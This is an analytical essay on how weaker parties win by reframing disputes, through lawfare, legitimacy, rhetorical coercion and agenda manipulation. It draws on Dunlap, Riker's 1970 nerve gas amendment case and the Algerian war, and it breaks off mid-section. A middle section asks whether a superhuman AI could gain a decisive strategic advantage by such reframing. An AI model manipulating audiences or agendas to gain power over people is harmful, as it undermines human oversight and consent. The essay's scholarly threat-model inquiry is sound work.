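# Winning by redefining the contest: lawfare, legitimacy and political reframing, and whether they would favour a superhuman AI

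## What it means to redefine a contest

Reframing a contest means changing what people take a dispute to be about, so that different arguments, judges or measures decide it. Weaker parties in politics, war and law have sometimes won this way against opponents they could not have beaten on the original terms. Political scientists, lawyers and soldiers have studied it under names such as framing, lawfare and rhetorical coercion. An AI that surpassed every human at using language and predicting people might be very good at reframing, but how much it would gain from this skill depends on what makes reframing succeed.

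Games leave little room for redefining the contest. Chess players know the rules in advance, an arbiter applies them, and checkmate ends the game. A player who is a rook down cannot propose that the prize go to the side with the better pawns, or appeal to the spectators. Players do sometimes negotiate playing conditions. Bobby Fischer, two games behind in the 1972 world championship, got the organisers to move the third game to a back room away from the cameras, but he still had to win it by the rules of chess, which he did. In a political dispute, the parties can contest the rules, the judge and the scoring while the dispute is going on. *Lawfare* (2009), by the American military lawyer Charles Dunlap, quotes a Chinese colonel who had said ten years earlier, "War has rules, but those rules are set by the West," and asked why a weak country should fight by other people's rules.

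A contestant can redefine a contest by changing its issue, forum, audience or measure of victory. The issue is the question people think they are answering. The forum is the institution that hears the dispute, under its own rules about who may speak and what it may decide. The audience is the third party whose judgment the contestants need, and the measure of victory is the standard by which that audience decides who has won. A forum need not be a place. Trachtman (2016), in an essay that began as a talk at the US Naval War College, describes arenas of contest that may be geographic or functional, physical or symbolic.

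One move often changes several of the four. *Lawfare* (Williams and Livingston, 2017), a review of the law professor Orde Kittrie's book of the same name, describes how the Palestinian Authority used its membership of UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, to request that the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem be listed as a World Heritage site in danger. The Authority then presented the listing as an acknowledgement that Israeli settlement policy threatened one of Christianity's holiest places, hoping to divide Israel from its Christian allies. This changed the issue from territory to heritage, moved the forum to a UN committee, and widened the audience to include Christians abroad. UNESCO, however, said it listed the church as in danger because water was leaking into the building, and the listing did not change any borders.

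One side in a conflict can change the measure of victory by carelessness as well as by design. The law of war forbids civilian deaths that are excessive in relation to the military advantage sought, but it does not require that there be none. In 2008 a NATO spokesman in Afghanistan said the alliance would hold its fire if even one civilian casualty was likely. Dunlap complains that such statements gave the Taliban a way to avoid air strikes by staying close to civilians. They also encouraged the public to count any civilian death as a NATO failure, which is a stricter standard than the law sets.

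### Lawfare

Dunlap gave the word "lawfare" its current military meaning. In *Law and Military Interventions* (2001), which he presented at a Harvard conference that November while a colonel in the US Air Force, he described a method of warfare in which "law is used as a means of realizing a military objective". By 2009 he preferred a definition in which a party uses law, properly or improperly, "as a substitute for traditional military means" in pursuit of a military goal. One can test a case against the newer definition by asking whether the actor would otherwise have needed force. The definition also covers both honest uses of law and abuses.

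Dunlap explains the mechanism using the nineteenth-century war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that victory takes the combined energies of a people, its government and its army. American forces traditionally attack the enemy's army. An opponent who cannot defeat the American army can instead attack the American people's support for the war, by making it appear that the United States is breaking the law. Dunlap's example is the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which the coalition bombed in 1991 in the belief that it was a command post, while the families of Iraqi officials were sheltering inside. Pictures of the bodies worried coalition leaders, who put the city virtually off limits to further attack, something Iraq's air defences had been unable to achieve.

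Dunlap considers the strike lawful and takes it to show that the mere perception of illegality has military effects. Human Rights Watch, in a report on the air war later in 1991, disagreed that it was lawful, because the coalition had given no warning before hitting a building known to have served as a shelter. Iraq filed no suit, won no ruling and lost the war. The case supports the limited claim that an audience's sense of what is lawful can take one option away from a much stronger party. The word "lawfare" fits the case only loosely. Schiffman (2022), in *Great Power Use of Lawfare*, notes that some scholars regard lawfare as merely a kind of strategic communication, and the Al Firdos case looks more like that than like litigation.

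Schiffman traces the practice to the early 1600s, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that the seas were free to all. In Schiffman's telling, this argument secured trade routes for the Dutch East India Company that Dutch arms could never have won from Portugal. But the Dutch used force alongside legal argument. The company's men had already captured a Portuguese ship by force when Grotius wrote to defend the capture, and the Dutch went on fighting the Portuguese in Asia for decades.

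Dunlap probably came to use "lawfare" as a neutral term after some years of argument. His 2001 paper focuses on "cynical manipulation" of the law by opponents of the United States, and allows only in a parenthesis that lawfare sometimes reduces suffering. In The Washington Times (2007), he recalled that his concern had been with the use and abuse of law by America's opponents. In *Does Lawfare Need an Apologia?* (2010), however, he insists that he always meant the word neutrally, and compares law to a weapon that can serve good or bad purposes. He gives two examples of American lawfare. Before the 2001 campaign in Afghanistan, the United States bought exclusive rights to selected commercial satellite images, so it did not need a military way to keep them from its enemies. Sanctions also left the Iraqi air force so short of aircraft and spare parts that none of its planes flew against the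 2003 invasion. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, suggested on the blog Lawfare that Dunlap broadened his definition partly to answer people who had misread or misappropriated it.

Others kept the hostile sense. The 2005 US National Defense Strategy listed international forums, judicial processes and terrorism together as means used in a "strategy of the weak". The Lawfare Project, an advocacy group, defines the term as an abuse of law against Western democracy. Irani (2017), in *'Lawfare', US military discourse, and the colonial constitution of law and war*, argues that American military and government lawyers present non-Western appeals to the laws of war as tools of war rather than as law, and that they draw on colonial ideas about which peoples are capable of law. If that is right, calling a lawsuit "lawfare" is itself a reframing, because it shifts the audience's attention from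 whether the claim is sound to whose side it helps. Irani also records an opposite usage. In 2001, the year of Dunlap's paper, the anthropologist John Comaroff used "lawfare" for the coercive use of legal means to conquer and control indigenous peoples.

In domestic politics the word's meaning has shifted further. *What Is This “Lawfare” I Keep Hearing About?* (2023), a post on the opinion blog Naked Capitalism, found that people mostly used it for an alleged legal war on Donald Trump, and concluded that it might mean no more than aggressive litigation.

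Kittrie's book, *Lawfare: Law as a Weapon of War* (2016), divides lawfare into two categories, which the philosopher of law Finkelstein (2017) sets out in a review. Instrumental lawfare uses a legal tool to get a result that might otherwise require force. In 2012, for example, Britain wanted to stop a shipment of Russian helicopter gunships to Syria, but intercepting the ship would have risked a wider conflict. The government instead got a London insurer, the Standard Club, to cancel the policy on the shipment, and the Russians had to send it home. The other category, compliance-leverage disparity lawfare, exploits the fact that the law constrains one side more than the other, as when fighters shelter in a hospital because they expect the enemy to respect it. Williams and Livingston cite another of Kittrie's examples, from diplomacy, in which China signs binding nonproliferation treaties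 that hold its rivals back and supplies its own allies with nuclear technology through proxies.

Both categories depend on circumstances as well as cleverness. Britain needed an insurer it could influence. The fighters in the hospital need an enemy that cares about the law, or about people who do. Against an army that cares about neither, the tactic only gets patients killed.

Finkelstein mainly criticises Kittrie for stretching the concept of lawfare. Kittrie includes the Palestinian campaign for recognition as a state, but if every use of law to advance a national interest is lawfare, the line between war and diplomacy disappears. A commentary from King's College London makes a similar point about peacetime, when it is hard to distinguish lawfare from strategic human rights litigation. Dombrowski and Reich (2026), in *Lawfare Is Not Enough*, reserve "lawfare" for the coercive and tactical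 part of what they call legal statecraft, which also includes building consensus and institutions. Dunlap's test, whether law is used as a substitute for force, remains the most usable. A small state that sues over territory it could never take by force is practising lawfare in his neutral sense, whether or not its case is good.

### Legitimacy and the size of the audience

Most of these examples work through what onlookers believe, above all about legitimacy. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Ian Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. He distinguishes it from two other reasons for compliance, fear of punishment and self-interest. The sociologist Mark Suchman had defined it more broadly in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate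 by the norms of some society. Here, legitimacy combines the two definitions and means the belief, held by those whose consent matters, that an actor or rule ought to be obeyed or accepted.

On either definition, legitimacy exists in the minds of particular people. An army can lose it at home while keeping it abroad, and can lose it over an act that a court would later find lawful. A ruler whom nobody thinks legitimate can still rule, but has to use force or favours to get people to obey. A weaker party can therefore try to damage its opponent's legitimacy among the people who supply the opponent's money, votes or soldiers. If it succeeds, it makes the opponent's strength harder to sustain without having to match it.

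Who those people are is also open to dispute. E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how far the audience becomes involved in it. Onlookers usually far outnumber the original participants, and they are never perfectly neutral. Suppose three people are fighting one while twenty others watch. If twelve of the watchers join the lone fighter and eight join the three, the weaker side now leads by thirteen to eleven, though none of the original fighters has grown stronger. Schattschneider concluded that whoever is winning a private quarrel will want to keep it private, while the loser has good reason to make it public.

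A weaker party that widens a conflict is gambling on who joins, because new participants have purposes of their own and may side with its opponent. Institutions also decide who can join. Schattschneider called organisation "the mobilization of bias" because every set of procedures lets some conflicts in and keeps others out. An audience that does join can affect the outcome only if it controls something the contestants need. Dunlap's 2001 paper gives a military example. Even if the American public stays firm, voters in an allied country may turn against a war, and their government may then refuse the bases and overflight rights that the US Air Force depends on.

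### Cornering an opponent without persuading him

In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson argue that a claimant can often win without changing an opponent's mind. They point out that observers can rarely tell whether a politician who gives way has been persuaded. Often it is enough that the politician runs out of things he can say in public, which Krebs and Jackson call rhetorical coercion.

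Krebs and Jackson's model has three parties: a claimant who wants something, an opponent who can grant or refuse it, and a public watching both. The claimant's argument consists of a frame, which is the set of terms used to describe the issue, and implications, which are the policy said to follow from those terms. Krebs and Jackson apply the model to the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men have been subject to conscription since 1956. Druze leaders argued that their community deserved equal treatment because it shared the burden of defence. Their frame was that military service makes a full citizen, and the implications included fair budgets for Druze towns.

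The opponent can accept or reject each part, which gives four possible replies. Those below are invented to illustrate the cells.

| | Accepts the implications | Rejects the implications |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the frame** | "They serve as we do, so their towns should have equal budgets." The claimant wins outright. | "They serve as we do, but service earns a soldier's pension and has no bearing on town budgets." The argument moves to what follows from service. |
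| **Rejects the frame** | "Poor towns need money, whoever lives there." The claimant gets the budget but loses the principle, and cannot build the next claim on it. | "Citizenship here rests on nationhood, and service earns no special budget." The parties dispute the terms themselves. |

An opponent who wants to refuse will look for a reply in the right-hand column, and the claimant answers each one with material the public already accepts. If the opponent praises service but denies that it earns anything beyond a pension, the claimant can quote the opponent's own speeches about soldiers as equal partners in the state. If he rejects the frame, the claimant can ask whether he means to tell Jewish soldiers that their service has no bearing on their citizenship. At some point every remaining reply would lose him more public support than conceding would, and he may then concede without changing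 his mind.

The Druze did obtain more from the state than other Arab citizens, which fits the model, but there is a rival explanation. The historian Kais Firro, in *The Druzes in the Jewish State* (1999), describes a government that had its own interest in separating the Druze from other Arabs, so it may have given up little by making concessions to a small and useful minority. The same argument later failed. In 2018 Israel's parliament passed a basic law that reserved the right of national self-determination in the state to the Jewish people. Tens of thousands of people joined a Druze-led protest in Tel Aviv, where speakers invoked the community's service and its war dead. The law's defenders replied that it concerned the nation's identity and did not affect individual rights. Enough of the Israeli public accepted that reply, and the law stayed as it was.

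Krebs and Jackson attach two conditions to their model. The first is that the public must matter to the decision, because an opponent who needs nobody's consent can lose the argument and still refuse. The second, which the failure in 2018 helps to explain, is that the public must accept only a limited stock of arguments. If almost any reply is acceptable, the opponent always has another one, and nobody can force him to concede. A claimant can choose well from the existing stock and may add to it over years, but cannot create a principle on the spot and have a whole society hold it.

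### The question about AI

Skill clearly plays some part in redefining a contest. Somebody has to notice that another frame is available, guess which replies an audience will tolerate and pick the forum where the claim is most likely to succeed. The political scientist William Riker called the related art of winning by rearranging the choices or issues, while everyone's preferences stay the same, "heresthetic". An AI system that had read every precedent and could predict people's reactions better than any politician would probably do these things well.

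Winning more disputes falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised that phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. In less dramatic terms, its holder could get its way against all opposition combined. That opposition would include people who refuse to listen, officials who control the forum, and rivals with capable AI advisers of their own. The conditions that recur in work on lawfare and rhetoric, such as an audience with power over the outcome and an opponent who cares what that audience thinks, are part of the speaker's circumstances. A sufficiently able speaker might be able to create them, or might have to take circumstances as they are, like everyone else. Could an AI with superhuman skill in language and in modelling people gain a decisive strategic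 advantage by redefining contests?

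## Winning a vote by changing the issue: the nerve gas amendment of 1970

Legislatures make it easier to study how someone redefines a contest, because they have written rules and record who voted for what. One of the twelve stories of political strategy in Riker's *The art of political manipulation* (1986) is about Senator Warren Magnuson, who did not want a shipment of nerve gas to pass through Washington State. In Riker's account, Magnuson won the votes of senators who cared little about his state by arguing that the shipment threatened the Senate's power over treaties.

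### The shipment from Okinawa

The United States still governed Okinawa in 1970, and its army kept chemical weapons there. A leak in July 1969 had injured about two dozen people and made the stockpile public, and that November President Nixon agreed to return the island to Japan. The army planned to send the weapons by ship to the Bangor naval base in Washington, then by train to its depot at Umatilla, in eastern Oregon, according to Cascade PBS's *How Umatilla chemical weapons changed NW history* (2011). Officials told Washington's governor to prepare to evacuate 150,000 people from 1,300 square miles in case of an accident. Protesters in Seattle lay in the streets as if dead, and others threatened to block the trains. Magnuson and Oregon's two senators introduced a bill to cut off money for such shipments, but it had no chance of passing in time.

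Amending a bill already before the Senate was quicker. Mike Gravel of Alaska gave his name to an amendment to the foreign military sales bill, which the Senate passed in June 1970. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) summarises the amendment as barring the use of any funds to transport chemical munitions from Okinawa to the United States.

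Riker is interested in how Magnuson argued for the amendment. A plea on behalf of the north-west gave most senators little reason to defy the Pentagon. But late in 1969, on the initiative of Harry Byrd of Virginia, the Senate had declared that the president should not change Okinawa's status without its advice and consent. Magnuson connected the gas to that declaration by arguing that the president was clearing the weapons off the island to prepare for its return, and so was acting on an agreement with Japan before the Senate had considered it. Senators with no interest in Seattle's safety could now vote for the amendment to defend the Senate's authority.

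Magnuson was appealing to a concern the Senate already had about its powers. It had spent more than seven weeks on the bill, largely because of the Cooper-Church amendment, which barred money for American involvement in Cambodia after 30 June unless Congress specifically authorised it. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (1970) shows that provision passing by 58 votes to 37 and the whole bill by 75 to 20, with Magnuson and Gravel both in favour. Senators could evidently vote together without agreeing on what they were voting about. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, called the result a breakthrough in reasserting the Senate's responsibilities in foreign policy. Bob Dole of Kansas, who also voted for the bill, called it a reaffirmation of the president's powers in a statement that day (Robert J. Dole Archive, 1970) and denied that it repudiated the president.

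Byrd's interest in Okinawa also went beyond this vote. The Congressional Record (1971) records him speaking about the island a year later, the day before the United States and Japan signed the agreement to return it. He began with the terms of the 1951 peace treaty with Japan.

The practical effect of the Senate's vote is harder to judge. The administration appears to have dropped the Oregon plan in late May, after the protests and a lawsuit, so public pressure had probably kept the gas out of Magnuson's state before the Senate acted. The ban still ruled out the other states. Congress made it law in January 1971, and the army took the weapons to Johnston Island in the Pacific.

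### Heresthetic and persuasion

In their memoir *William Harrison Riker*, Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle credit their colleague with bringing game theory and social choice theory into political science. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Riker drew on it for his idea of heresthetic, which means winning without changing anyone's preferences. He named the idea in the 1980s from a Greek word for choosing.

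Another of his twelve stories shows heresthetic without any persuasion. In 1980 the Virginia Senate voted on whether to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution. Its forty members were evenly divided, and the lieutenant governor was expected to break the tie in the amendment's favour. One opponent, John Chichester, defeated the amendment by abstaining, citing a possible conflict of interest. The vote was then twenty to nineteen in favour, which left no tie to break and was one short of the twenty-one votes needed for ratification.

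Magnuson's move was different because it depended on other senators accepting what he said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 senators object to the shipment, 45 will back the Pentagon regardless, and 35 are indifferent to the gas but protective of the Senate's powers. If the question is whether the north-west should accept the gas, the 35 defer to the Pentagon and the amendment loses by 80 to 20. If the question is whether the president may act on a treaty before the Senate does, the 35 join the 20 and the amendment wins by 55 to 45, although no senator has changed his mind about nerve gas or the Constitution.

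I think the 35 did change their minds about a question of fact, since they came to believe that the shipment bears on the treaty. I think this leaves Riker with a weaker distinction than he wanted, which is that Magnuson had to change which of their values senators applied to this vote, but not the values themselves. A senator who had supported Byrd's declaration may also have found it awkward to explain a vote against Magnuson, which comes close to rhetorical coercion.

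### Why majorities can go in circles

Riker drew his general theory from a weakness in majority rule that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three committee members must choose a site for the weapons. From best to worst, the first ranks the sites Oregon, Alaska, Utah; the second ranks them Alaska, Utah, Oregon; and the third ranks them Utah, Oregon, Alaska. Oregon beats Alaska, Alaska beats Utah, and Utah beats Oregon, each by two votes to one. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which political scientists call a majority cycle.

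In a cycle, the order of voting determines the result. A chair who wants Oregon can put Alaska against Utah first. Alaska wins that vote, then loses to Oregon. The last site to enter wins, provided members vote for the site they prefer at each stage.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot arise when the options lie along a single line, such as a level of spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from his favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. With two or more issues, cycles are usually possible.

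Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 how far things can go once it has. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each policy is a point in a space of at least two dimensions, one for each issue.
- Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is nearer to it.
- Voters decide between two policies at a time by majority, and vote sincerely, without looking ahead to later votes.
- No policy can hold its own against all the others.

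Under these assumptions, a finite series of votes can lead from any policy x to any other policy y, with each policy beating the one before it. An agenda-setter who knows the voters' ideal points can therefore lead them to any policy. The last assumption almost always holds. With an odd number of voters, a stable policy must be the median in every direction at once, and a small shift in one voter's ideal point is generally enough to break this condition.

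In this example, three voters have ideal points A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (2, 3). The current policy is (2, 1), near the middle of the triangle they form. The agenda-setter offers three new policies in turn, and a voter supports a new policy if it is nearer to their ideal point than the one in force. The table gives the distance from each voter's ideal point to each policy.

| Policy | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Votes in favour |
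|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the start | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.80 | 3.35 | 1.80 | A and C |
| (1.2, -1.2) | 1.70 | 3.05 | 4.28 | A and B |
| (6, 2) | 6.32 | 2.83 | 4.12 | B and C |

A and C both gain from the first change, at B's expense. B is now so badly off that he will vote for the second change to get a small improvement, even though it hurts C badly. C will then join B in voting to move to (6, 2), far outside the triangle. A majority supported every change, yet all three voters end up further from their ideal points than when they began.

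The manoeuvre works only if the agenda-setter can stop the voting once (6, 2) has won, because (2, 1) would beat it unanimously if anyone could propose it again. The voters must also not foresee the later votes. If they know the whole agenda in advance, A can work out at the second vote that (1.2, -1.2) would go on to lose to (6, 2), and (6, 2) is much worse for him than the current policy, (1, 1.5). He therefore votes against (1.2, -1.2), although he prefers it to (1, 1.5). C does the same, so the policy stays at (1, 1.5), which also survives the last vote, and the agenda-setter gets only one small change.

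The nerve gas vote involved a second dimension, as the mathematics does, but it was not itself a cycle, because a yes-or-no vote on one amendment cannot produce one. With only one dimension, a politician on the losing side cannot beat the median voter's position. Riker advises such a politician to bring in another issue that will split the majority against him.

### Rules that hold a majority still

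If McKelvey's theorem described real legislatures, their policies should change far more than they do. Kenneth Shepsle offered an explanation in 1979. Legislatures send different issues to different committees and often forbid amendments unrelated to the subject under debate. These rules can produce what he called a structure-induced equilibrium, a policy that is stable because the rules keep out the proposals that would beat it.

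Suppose the same three voters may change only one coordinate at a time. On the horizontal issue their ideal positions are 0, 2 and 4, with a median of 2. On the vertical issue they are 0, 0 and 3, with a median of 0. From (2, 1), A and B will vote to move down to (2, 0), and from there no change in a single coordinate can win a majority. A and C would both prefer (1.5, 0.5), but nobody can propose it because it changes two coordinates.

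Riker replied in 1980 that legislators choose their rules too. A majority that dislikes the policies a rule produces has a reason to change the rule, so the instability returns in the choice of rules. That is true in the long run, but a rule can still decide this month's vote. Changing it takes time and may need more than a bare majority, and legislators cannot easily foresee which side a new rule will help in ten years.

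The US Senate is unusual in having no general requirement that an amendment be relevant to its bill, whereas the House of Representatives does have one. Senators could therefore attach a ban on moving nerve gas to a bill about selling arms abroad. Under a strict relevance rule, Magnuson might not have had a vote in which to use his argument.

Other limits on the agenda-setter come from the voters' preferences. One policy covers another if it beats that policy and also beats everything that policy can beat. The uncovered set, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980, contains the policies that no other policy covers. In the worked example, (2, 1) covers (6, 2). All three voters prefer (2, 1) to (6, 2), so any majority that prefers (6, 2) to a third policy must also prefer (2, 1) to that policy. Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when voters look ahead, an agenda-setter cannot get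 them to adopt a policy that the starting policy covers.

McKelvey himself found in 1986 that the uncovered set lies within a limited distance of the centre of the voters' ideal points. His two results are compatible because the earlier one assumes voters who do not look ahead. In 2006, William Bianco and colleagues reanalysed a series of laboratory voting experiments and found that most outcomes fell inside the uncovered set. The committees did not always settle on the same policy, but their choices were rarely far from the centre.

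### Mackie's challenge to the historical cases

The political theorist Gerry Mackie doubts that Riker's cases happened as Riker told them. *Assuming irrational actors* (Mackie, 2009), a chapter of his book *Democracy Defended*, examines Riker's story about the direct election of US senators. According to Riker, Senator Chauncey Depew of New York tried in 1902 to split the majority behind the proposal by attaching a rider on voting rights. Southern senators who wanted direct elections would not accept federal protection of black voters, so the amended proposal would fail.

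Riker's story requires supporters of direct election to have let the rider pass even though they could see its purpose. If they were numerous enough to pass the original proposal, they could have voted the rider down, as A does in the worked example once he sees what the agenda will lead to. A simpler explanation for the delay is that direct election did not yet have enough support in a Senate whose members owed their seats to the old system. Across the book, Mackie examines the best-known reports of majority cycles and argues that almost all rest on doubtful readings of the facts or of the participants' preferences.

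The nerve gas case does not depend on a cycle, so his criticism of cycles does not apply to it. But the more general complaint, that Riker inferred a manoeuvre's effect from the fact that its author won, applies fully. A roll call records how senators voted but not why. Some may have voted for the amendment because they feared the gas, distrusted the army after the leak on Okinawa, or were angry with Nixon over Cambodia, and would have done so even if Magnuson had stayed silent. To show that Magnuson's argument decided the vote, we would need to find senators who had intended to vote the other way and changed sides because of it. Although the case is good evidence that this kind of reframing is possible, we can't infer much from it about how many votes reframing changes.

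### How hard it is to compute a winning agenda

The agenda-setter in the worked example had to find three proposals and put them in the right order. If that calculation were hard enough, its difficulty would protect the voters, and someone who calculated better than everyone else would have an advantage. In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied a related problem called election control, in which the chair alters the structure of an election, for instance by adding or removing candidates. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) credits them with proving that many kinds of control are NP-hard even under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The 2013 paper adds that under a two-stage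 voting rule, choosing how to break ties can also be NP-hard.

Choosing the order in which a parliament votes on proposals is a different problem from election control. Its computational complexity had not been studied until recently, according to *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023). *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) covers the two methods that parliaments commonly use, and finds that a computer can quickly identify a winning agenda for either if it knows every voter's preferences.

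One can see why for the method that pits proposals against each other in pairs. Suppose we draw an arrow from each proposal to every proposal it would beat. Leaving ties aside, a proposal can win under some order of voting exactly when the arrows lead from it to each of the others, directly or through other proposals. A computer can easily trace such paths, even with thousands of proposals.

Two further results from the same paper matter more for politics. In tests on real voting data, agenda control was typically impossible because no reordering would make the desired option win, as one would expect if cycles are as rare as Mackie believes. And when some of the voters' preferences are unknown, even deciding which proposals could win becomes NP-hard. The obstacle is missing information about what people want, which faster calculation does not supply.

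Hardness results also describe the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (2018), which studies voting rules under which even finding the winner is computationally hard, cites a 2013 survey by Jörg Rothe and Lena Schend of challenges to these "complexity shields". Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm argued in 2006 that no voting rule meeting some reasonable conditions is usually hard to manipulate. Their result concerns voters who misstate their preferences, so it does not apply directly to a chair who arranges the agenda. Still, a legislature with a hundred members and a handful of proposals is a small problem for a computer, so it should not count on complexity for protection.

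### Knowing the voters and controlling the vote

The skill lies mainly in knowing voters' preferences, and the agenda-setter has to know them precisely. Suppose C's ideal point is (2.5, 2.5) instead of (2, 3). The starting policy is then 1.58 away from him and the first proposal 1.80, so he joins B in voting against the proposal, and the plan fails at the first step. Magnuson needed less precise knowledge, namely that enough senators cared about the treaty power and would accept its connection with the gas. After twenty-five years in the Senate he knew his colleagues well, and the chamber's support for Byrd's declaration was on the public record. His inventive step was to notice that the declaration could be connected to a shipment of weapons.

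Everything else came from Magnuson's position and the Senate's rules. He could speak on the floor because voters in Washington State had elected him. Gravel, also an elected senator, could offer an amendment, and the Senate's loose rules let him attach it to a bill already moving through the Senate. A lobbyist who understood all hundred senators better would still have needed one of them to act.

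The right to reopen or close a vote can matter as much as the right to propose one. During the debate on the same bill, Robert Griffin of Michigan won a vote of 47 to 46 on an amendment to loosen the Cooper-Church restrictions. Mansfield moved to reconsider. The Senate agreed by 49 to 46, voted again, and rejected the amendment by 50 to 45. After the whole bill passed, Mansfield moved to reconsider that vote too, and the Senate set his motion aside, as it routinely does to make a result final. The agenda-setter in the worked example would need the same power to make the result final at (6, 2), before anyone could propose going back.

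## Winning over outside opinion: Algeria's war of independence

Unlike Magnuson, the National Liberation Front (FLN) had no seat in the body whose votes it needed. It began an armed revolt against French rule in Algeria on 1 November 1954. French law treated northern Algeria as part of France, and about a million European settlers lived there among eight or nine million Muslims. Over the next seven years the FLN got much of the world to treat the revolt as a question of self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political status. France accepted Algerian independence in 1962, although its army had by then reduced the rebels inside the country to scattered bands.

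In *A Diplomatic Revolution*, Connelly (2002) draws on French, American, British and Algerian archives to argue that the decisive struggles of the war took place abroad. He describes how France's bargaining position worsened while its military position improved, and calls this "the supreme paradox", a phrase he borrows from a biographer of Charles de Gaulle.

### An internal matter

The FLN's leaders did not expect to defeat France by force alone. Their founding proclamation listed "internationalization of the Algerian question" as its first external objective. France had a legal argument for keeping the dispute out of the United Nations, because the UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The FLN also had no standing at the UN, so it needed member states to act for it.

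Its first attempt, a Saudi petition to the Security Council, failed. The Council's president, an Iranian, called the affair "perfectly absurd". Yet on the same day a French foreign ministry official noted that the petition had made the American public aware of an Algerian question it hadn't known existed. In September 1955 the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, put Algeria on its agenda by 28 votes to 27. The French delegation walked out, and the Assembly dropped the item two months later.

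France weakened its case for keeping other nations out of Algeria by asking them for help. Three weeks into the revolt, the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, pressed the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, for a joint statement about outside influences in North Africa. Dulles replied that he did not see how France could draw support from other nations and also tell them to keep out. In March 1955 the French ambassador in London warned that allies who helped would claim a right of inspection. Early in 1957 another prime minister, Guy Mollet, explained France's Algerian policy to thirty-six ambassadors after saying that it did not concern the UN.

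### New York and Algiers in 1957

The FLN called a general strike in January 1957 to coincide with the UN General Assembly's next debate. One of its leaders, Larbi Ben M'Hidi, told his colleagues that they had to show the UN that the whole people obeyed the FLN. Most Muslims in Algiers stayed at home. French paratroopers broke the strike within days by tearing the shutters off shops and driving people to work in trucks.

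Over the following months the army destroyed the FLN's organisation in the city. It sent 24,000 people to internment centres, where soldiers systematically used torture. A senior police official found that almost 4,000 had disappeared by the end of the year. Ben M'Hidi died in custody.

The strike gained the FLN little in New York. An Assembly committee rejected, by a single vote, a call for UN-sponsored negotiations. The Assembly then adopted a milder text expressing hope for "a peaceful, democratic, and just solution". The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Question of Algeria* (1957) shows 75 states in favour, none against and one abstention. This was possible because each side could interpret the text in its own way. Ali Mahsas, an FLN official in Tunis, said the movement had risked its organisation "to make a noise at the United Nations".

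France also had far more money for persuasion. Connelly reports that the French office in New York placed propaganda films on local American television 1,579 times in January 1957 alone. The FLN's representatives calculated that France had spent $450,000 on one full-page newspaper advertisement, more than ten times their entire budget. They were capable advocates with good English and useful friends, but they did not win by reaching more people.

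The French army's methods gave the FLN better material for its publicity. Henri Alleg, a journalist whom French soldiers had tortured, published an account that sold 60,000 copies in France within weeks. The government banned it, and foreign editions became bestsellers. French diplomats complained that even announcing FLN losses damaged France's image abroad.

The FLN also committed atrocities. In 1957 its fighters killed the men of Melouza, a village loyal to a rival nationalist movement. France publicised the massacre, but its censors had kept American reporters away from the fighting for so long that the NBC newsman Chet Huntley advised viewers to reserve judgment.

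### Sakiet Sidi Youssef and the American loan

American opinion mattered because France needed American money. France was running out of foreign currency in 1957 and could not join the new European common market on schedule without foreign loans. In January 1958 Jean Monnet, the French official who had helped found the European institutions, reached a loan agreement that included French promises to cut military spending.

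On 8 February 1958, a market day, French aircraft bombed Sakiet Sidi Youssef, a Tunisian border town from which FLN gunners had forced down a French plane. The bombs hit a school and Red Cross trucks and killed 68 civilians. French aircraft had done the same to many Algerian villages, but Tunisia's president, Habib Bourguiba, could bring foreign reporters to this one within hours. American newspapers pointed out that most of the planes were American-made.

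Dulles had been reluctant to intervene, but he now feared that the West would lose all of North Africa. The United States and Britain sent mediators to settle the quarrel between France and Tunisia. In April President Eisenhower wrote to the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, urging him to accept terms acceptable to Tunisia. Gaillard agreed, and the National Assembly, furious at what deputies called an American diktat, brought down his government. In May, settlers and army officers in Algiers rebelled against the next government, which they suspected of planning to negotiate with the FLN. De Gaulle returned to power on 1 June.

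This was a large effect for the bombing of one small town, but it did not at first help the FLN. The officers had backed de Gaulle because they expected him to keep Algeria, and he stepped up the war. American financial pressure was also less direct than the sequence of events suggests. French officials who wanted peace had urged the Americans to be strict, hoping to use the loan to put pressure on their own ministers. The government made the promised cuts in its forces in Europe and protected the budget for Algeria. De Gaulle's finance minister then stabilised the currency without outside aid, so Washington lost most of this leverage before France made its largest concessions.

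### A government without territory

In September 1958 the FLN announced a provisional government of Algeria, based in Cairo. It controlled no territory, and governments normally expect a new state to control some before they recognise it. Thirteen states still recognised it within ten days, including most of the Arab countries, China and Indonesia. By June 1960 French intelligence counted 177 representatives of the provisional government in 38 countries, excluding Tunisia and Morocco.

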